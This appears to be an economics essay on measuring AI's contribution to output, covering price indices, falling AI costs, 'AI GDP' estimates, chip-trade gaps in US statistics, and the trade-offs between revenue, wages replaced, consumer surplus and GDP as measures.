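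The same process limits how much the economy gains from automating a task. When machines make something much cheaper, its share of spending often falls even though people buy more of it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the example of agriculture, which used to make up 90% of GDP and now makes up 0.8%. Doubling farm productivity back then would have freed 45% of the economy's resources for other uses, while doubling it today would free only 0.4%.

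The scarcer kinds of work increasingly determine total output. Trammell and Korinek state the general rule that when inputs cannot easily replace one another, output ends up growing as fast as the slowest-growing input, whose share of income approaches 100%. If AI only made machines more productive, they expect it would raise output somewhat without transforming growth. The result changes if AI can readily replace labour, meaning the elasticity of substitution rises above 1. Inference Magazine expects AI to add 3 to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end because of bottlenecks. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but far below the growth of any human-equivalent count.

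A task can take a larger share of spending even as it gets cheaper. Computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, according to Nordhaus, because people found new uses for computing faster than its price fell. Computers eventually mattered to the whole economy because the same rate of improvement has 23 times the effect when their share is 23 times larger. AI may be following the same path. Epoch AI reports that investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% in early 2026.

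### Ten times or 1.66 times

To add up different goods, a statistician has to choose prices, and that choice can greatly change the total when one price falls sharply. Suppose an economy produces only two kinds of service. At first, programmers do 100 debugging jobs at $75 each, and other workers supply 1,000 units of other services, also at $75 each. AI then cuts the price of debugging to $5 a job, and customers buy 10,000 jobs, while the price and quantity of other services stay the same.

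| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $82,500 | $825,000 | 10 times |
| New prices | $75,500 | $125,000 | 1.66 times |

The old prices overstate the value of most of the new jobs. If customers had thought those jobs were worth $75, they would already have been buying them, and the last job they buy now is worth only about $5 to them. The new prices understate the value of the original 100 jobs by counting each at $5.

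The Fisher index, a common compromise, is the geometric mean of the two results, which is 4.1 here. American statisticians also update the prices regularly and multiply the growth rates together, a method called chaining. With continual updating, measured output would rise by a factor of about 2.7 if the price and the number of jobs changed at steady percentage rates.

A human-equivalent count resembles the old-price figure. If each job takes a person an hour, the AI does 10,000 hours of human work. At the old wage, that work looks like $750,000 of output, but customers pay $50,000 for it. The error comes from valuing the last hour of AI work as highly as an hour of work that customers used to pay a person to do.

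### How fast AI work is getting cheaper

The 47% quarterly fall in the cost of a fixed level of AI ability, mentioned earlier, amounts to a 13-fold fall each year. Epoch AI published the estimate in September 2026, using five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. Electricity, batteries, DNA sequencing and computing never became cheaper that quickly. If some AI work initially sold for the same price as human work and then followed this trend, valuing it at the human wage would overstate its price by a factor of 13 after one year and 169 after two.

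Other measurements give different rates, and no single rate of decline applies to all AI work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices for frontier models fell by a factor of five to ten a year on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

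In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) show how much such prices can affect an estimate of output. They imagine all American AI systems and data centres on an island that buys electricity and labour from the rest of the country and sells it AI services. They call the island's net output "AI GDP". In ordinary dollars, it grew by about 145% a year, from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, which is about the revenue of American passenger airlines.

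They then adjust for quality. The price of a token from a model of fixed ability fell about 35-fold a year, but the number of tokens per answer grew about 2.2-fold a year, so the price of an answer fell about 16-fold a year. With this adjustment, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year. In 2023 dollars, it reached $31 trillion in 2025, roughly the size of the US economy.

Buying the same AI performance in 2023 would have cost something like $31 trillion, which nobody would have paid, so the figure does not mean that AI produced as much value as everyone in America. Korinek and McKelvey say that the link between benchmark performance and economic value is uncertain, and that conventional GDP has so far been accurate in showing only a modest effect on people's welfare. They estimate that even if all the measured improvement had passed into final goods, it would have added about four percentage points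 to US growth in 2025.

### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. An AI service that a business buys is usually an intermediate good, so it enters GDP only through what the business sells. A free AI answer to someone's question about a rash adds nothing to GDP directly, however useful it is.

GDP can fall when people become better off. If a taxpayer stops paying an accountant $300 and completes the same return with a free chatbot, the $300 disappears from GDP unless the accountant finds other work. AI could move a good deal of work from the market to the user in this way, just as travel websites let people do part of a travel agent's job.

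Quality improvements are also hard to record. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the model gets much better, a statistician has to estimate how much more the customer is getting. Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell more than twice as fast as the official price index for computers. Part of the difference was legitimate, because people were also buying screens, drives and software, whose prices fell more slowly.

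New kinds of product cause a related problem because they have no earlier price. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that American statisticians overstated telecommunications inflation by 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. An AI service that does something no person could, such as checking a 300-page medical record in 12 seconds, would cause the same problem.

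Some analysts think the missing value is already large. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that the AI infrastructure boom had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion since 2022, mostly without showing up in the official figures. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* suggests that unrecorded AI output could eventually make up most economic activity. But economists who looked for missing output during the productivity slowdown that followed the internet boom concluded that it was real but too small to explain the slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion. They think AI could be different because it may replace people, whereas earlier computers helped people work, so the gains were limited by what people could do.

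### The Nvidia-sized hole

A more specific gap comes from the way statisticians record trade in chips. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives an example. Nvidia designs a chip in the United States and pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make it. It sells the chip abroad to a server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys the chip, inside a server, for $50,000.

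Nvidia has added $30,000 of value and foreign companies have added $20,000. American statisticians record $50,000 of domestic investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the transaction adds nothing to measured GDP. They should also add $30,000 of exports, but they don't, because the chip never crossed the US border on its way to the server maker and no foreign company paid Nvidia separately for its design.

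Epoch AI estimates that this made US growth over the year to August 2026 look about 0.3 percentage points lower than it was. For comparison, official growth in the latest quarter was 1.5%. If Nvidia's profits kept growing exponentially, the gap could reach almost two points by the end of 2028. The estimate uses Nvidia's US-booked operating income as a reasonable but inexact stand-in for the missing value.

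The profits do appear in gross domestic income, which adds up what people and companies earn instead of what they spend. It should equal GDP, but income statistics have larger errors of their own, partly because people underreport their earnings. In early 2026, measured income was 0.9% below GDP even though it included Nvidia's profits. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave the missing value out of their figures because it belongs to an American company, so the sum of all countries' GDPs doesn't include it either.

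International guidelines already classify such sales as exports, but the US Bureau of Economic Analysis lacks the data to record them. Some critics have also objected that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would undermine efforts to bring manufacturing home. Correcting the figures would give a better estimate of what Nvidia earns from designing chips, but it would not show whether the models running on those chips do useful work.

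### Five measures of one system

Economists could value AI by its revenue, the wages it replaces, the share of tasks it can do, what its users gain, or its effect on GDP growth. These measures give very different results for a system that excels only in memory and throughput.

Suppose a town's 100 lawyers handle 1,000 cases a year. Each case takes 100 hours of reading and 100 hours of advising, negotiating and arguing. At $75 an hour, the client pays $15,000. An AI system takes over the reading for $50 a case, and a lawyer spends ten hours checking what it found. The cost per case falls to $8,300. Measured by reading speed alone, the system counts as 3,150 people, as in the earlier example.

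The table also shows what happens if the system reads twice as fast or becomes reliable enough that checking takes only one hour.

| Measure | With the system | Twice the reading speed | One hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent count | 3,150 | 6,300 | 3,150 |
| AI revenue | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Wages replaced, after checking | $6.75 million | $6.75 million | $7.43 million |
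| Share of tasks, weighted by old wages | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clients' savings | $6.70 million | $6.70 million | $7.38 million |
| Increase in GDP | $0 to $6.70 million | $0 to $6.70 million | $0 to $7.38 million |

Doubling the AI system's reading speed doubles the count of human equivalents but benefits nobody, because the reading already takes almost no time. Better reliability saves lawyers another 9,000 hours a year without changing the count.

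AI revenue is easy to measure, and it does not increase with useless speed unless customers pay for that speed. But in this town, revenue is less than 1% of the gain. It is also zero for free services, and it would fall if competition cut the price from $50 to $5, even though the system would be just as useful.

The wages replaced are a much closer measure here, because clients were paying lawyers to read. They would be misleading if the system also read 10,000 old files that no client would have paid for, since valuing each file at 100 hours of work would add $75 million of imaginary benefit. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 American workers, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. This is good evidence that some replacement is happening, but estimating its dollar value would require knowing how many hours were involved and what they used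 to cost.

A share of tasks weighted by value cannot exceed 100%, so superhuman reading cannot make up for poor judgement. But the weights are hard to keep up to date. Reading was half the cost of a case before the system arrived, and reading and checking together are now about 10%. Many tests don't weight tasks by value. Nordhaus noticed that a standard benchmark for personal computers gave a particle physics calculation the same weight as word processing. The Remote Labor Index avoids part of the problem by using whole projects, because a system that could only read would probably fail nearly all of them.

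Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. It can include free services and things that no person could do, so it is the most complete measure of what users gain. But calculating it requires knowing what people would have bought at prices nobody charged. In the debugging example, customers gain at least $7,000, because the original 100 jobs each cost $70 less. If nearly all the new jobs had been worth almost $75 to customers, the total gain would be close to $700,000. A straight demand line between the two prices gives about $354,000, and a curve with constant elasticity gives about $61,000.

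Consumer surplus also leaves out anyone who loses. If the lawyers had kept charging $15,000, the savings would have gone to their firms instead of the clients. If they cut their prices and some then found no other work, part of the clients' gain would be wages the lawyers lost.

The effect on GDP depends on what the lawyers do with the 90,000 hours they no longer spend reading. If they find other work worth $75 an hour, the town produces about $6.7 million more a year. If they find none, the town still handles 1,000 cases and its total output does not rise. GDP therefore captures bottlenecks outside the law firm that every other measure in the table misses. But in a real economy, interest rates, harvests and oil prices change GDP at the same time, so nobody could isolate one system's contribution.

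### What a better measure would need

A good measure would value AI work at what one more unit is worth now, not at the wage of the person who used to do it. For services people pay for, current prices are a reasonable guide if statisticians update them often. For free services, economists can ask people how much they would accept to give one up for a month, though people often find this hard to answer.

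The measure would also count whole outputs, such as settled cases or software that people use, rather than pages read or lines of code. In the software studies described earlier, coding activity rose much faster than releases.

The measure would subtract the cost of the time people spend instructing, checking and correcting the system, and of the mistakes they miss, from the value of those outputs. In the legal example, suppose the system overlooks a decisive document in one case out of 50 and the client loses $200,000. That is an average loss of $4,000 a case, about 60% of the $6,700 saved. The system would still be worth using, but the measure would overstate its value unless people found out about the losses and included them.

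To account for bottlenecks, an economist would compare total output with and without additional AI capacity, with everything else unchanged. Companies could do this more easily than governments. A law firm could give some offices twice as many agents as others and see whether they settled more cases. The result would apply only to the way the firm was organised at the time, so the firm would have to repeat the comparison as people rearranged their work.

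Value with no human counterpart has to be measured separately because there is no wage to compare it with. Nordhaus describes an ideal index that would include tasks nobody could yet perform, priced at the level where demand for them would fall to zero. He considered this index far beyond the available data, even for ordinary computers. For the medical record check, an economist could instead estimate how many bad drug reactions it prevents and what people would pay to avoid them.

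Governments could already collect much of the basic information. Korinek and McKelvey propose a satellite account, a set of figures published alongside GDP that would cover AI across all the industries that make or use it. They need better data on how much profit AI companies make and on how companies divide their chips between training and inference, where they had to assume an even split. Measuring the value of the work AI does would be harder, because users have most of the relevant information.

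### Whether output warns too late

Measures of output can show little change until very late, which may be a good reason to keep measuring capability. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but according to Inference Magazine, electricity did not overtake steam as the US economy's main source of power until 1920. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and their effect appeared there only in the mid-1990s. AI may follow a similar pattern, since automating the last few tasks in a job can bring most of the benefit.

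Most economic data seem normal, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that people who work on AI find it impossible to reconcile what the technology can do with the economy staying normal. Clark has an obvious stake in the technology's importance, though he also sees more of its use than most economists do.

Korinek and McKelvey make the most detailed case for early measurement. They argue that conventional data don't show AI's growing capacity while falling prices offset it. Once AI can replace workers broadly, its price may start to depend on human wages instead of on last year's models, and stop falling so quickly. Output could then jump within a few years. A finance ministry that relied on conventional data for a ten-year forecast might not have prepared for the loss of income tax, and a central bank might still be setting interest rates for a slow-growing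 economy. Better statistics also take time to prepare, and governments started counting research as investment only decades after economists first proposed it.

This is a good argument for looking at more than GDP, but it doesn't justify using the human-equivalent count. By about 1950, according to Nordhaus's measure, American machines had matched one human calculator for every hour worked. Anyone who took that as a sign of an imminent boom would have waited more than 40 years for the surge of the 1990s, while the count rose by a factor of billions. A warning that early is not much more useful to a finance ministry than a late one.

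Other early signs are closer to output. If clients accepted a growing share of AI's whole projects without corrections, that would mean the need for checking was limiting AI's output less. If AI prices began to fall more slowly because employers were choosing AI over people, and not because chips were scarce, that would suggest that the change Korinek and McKelvey describe had begun. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is an average since 2023, so it cannot rule out a recent slowdown.
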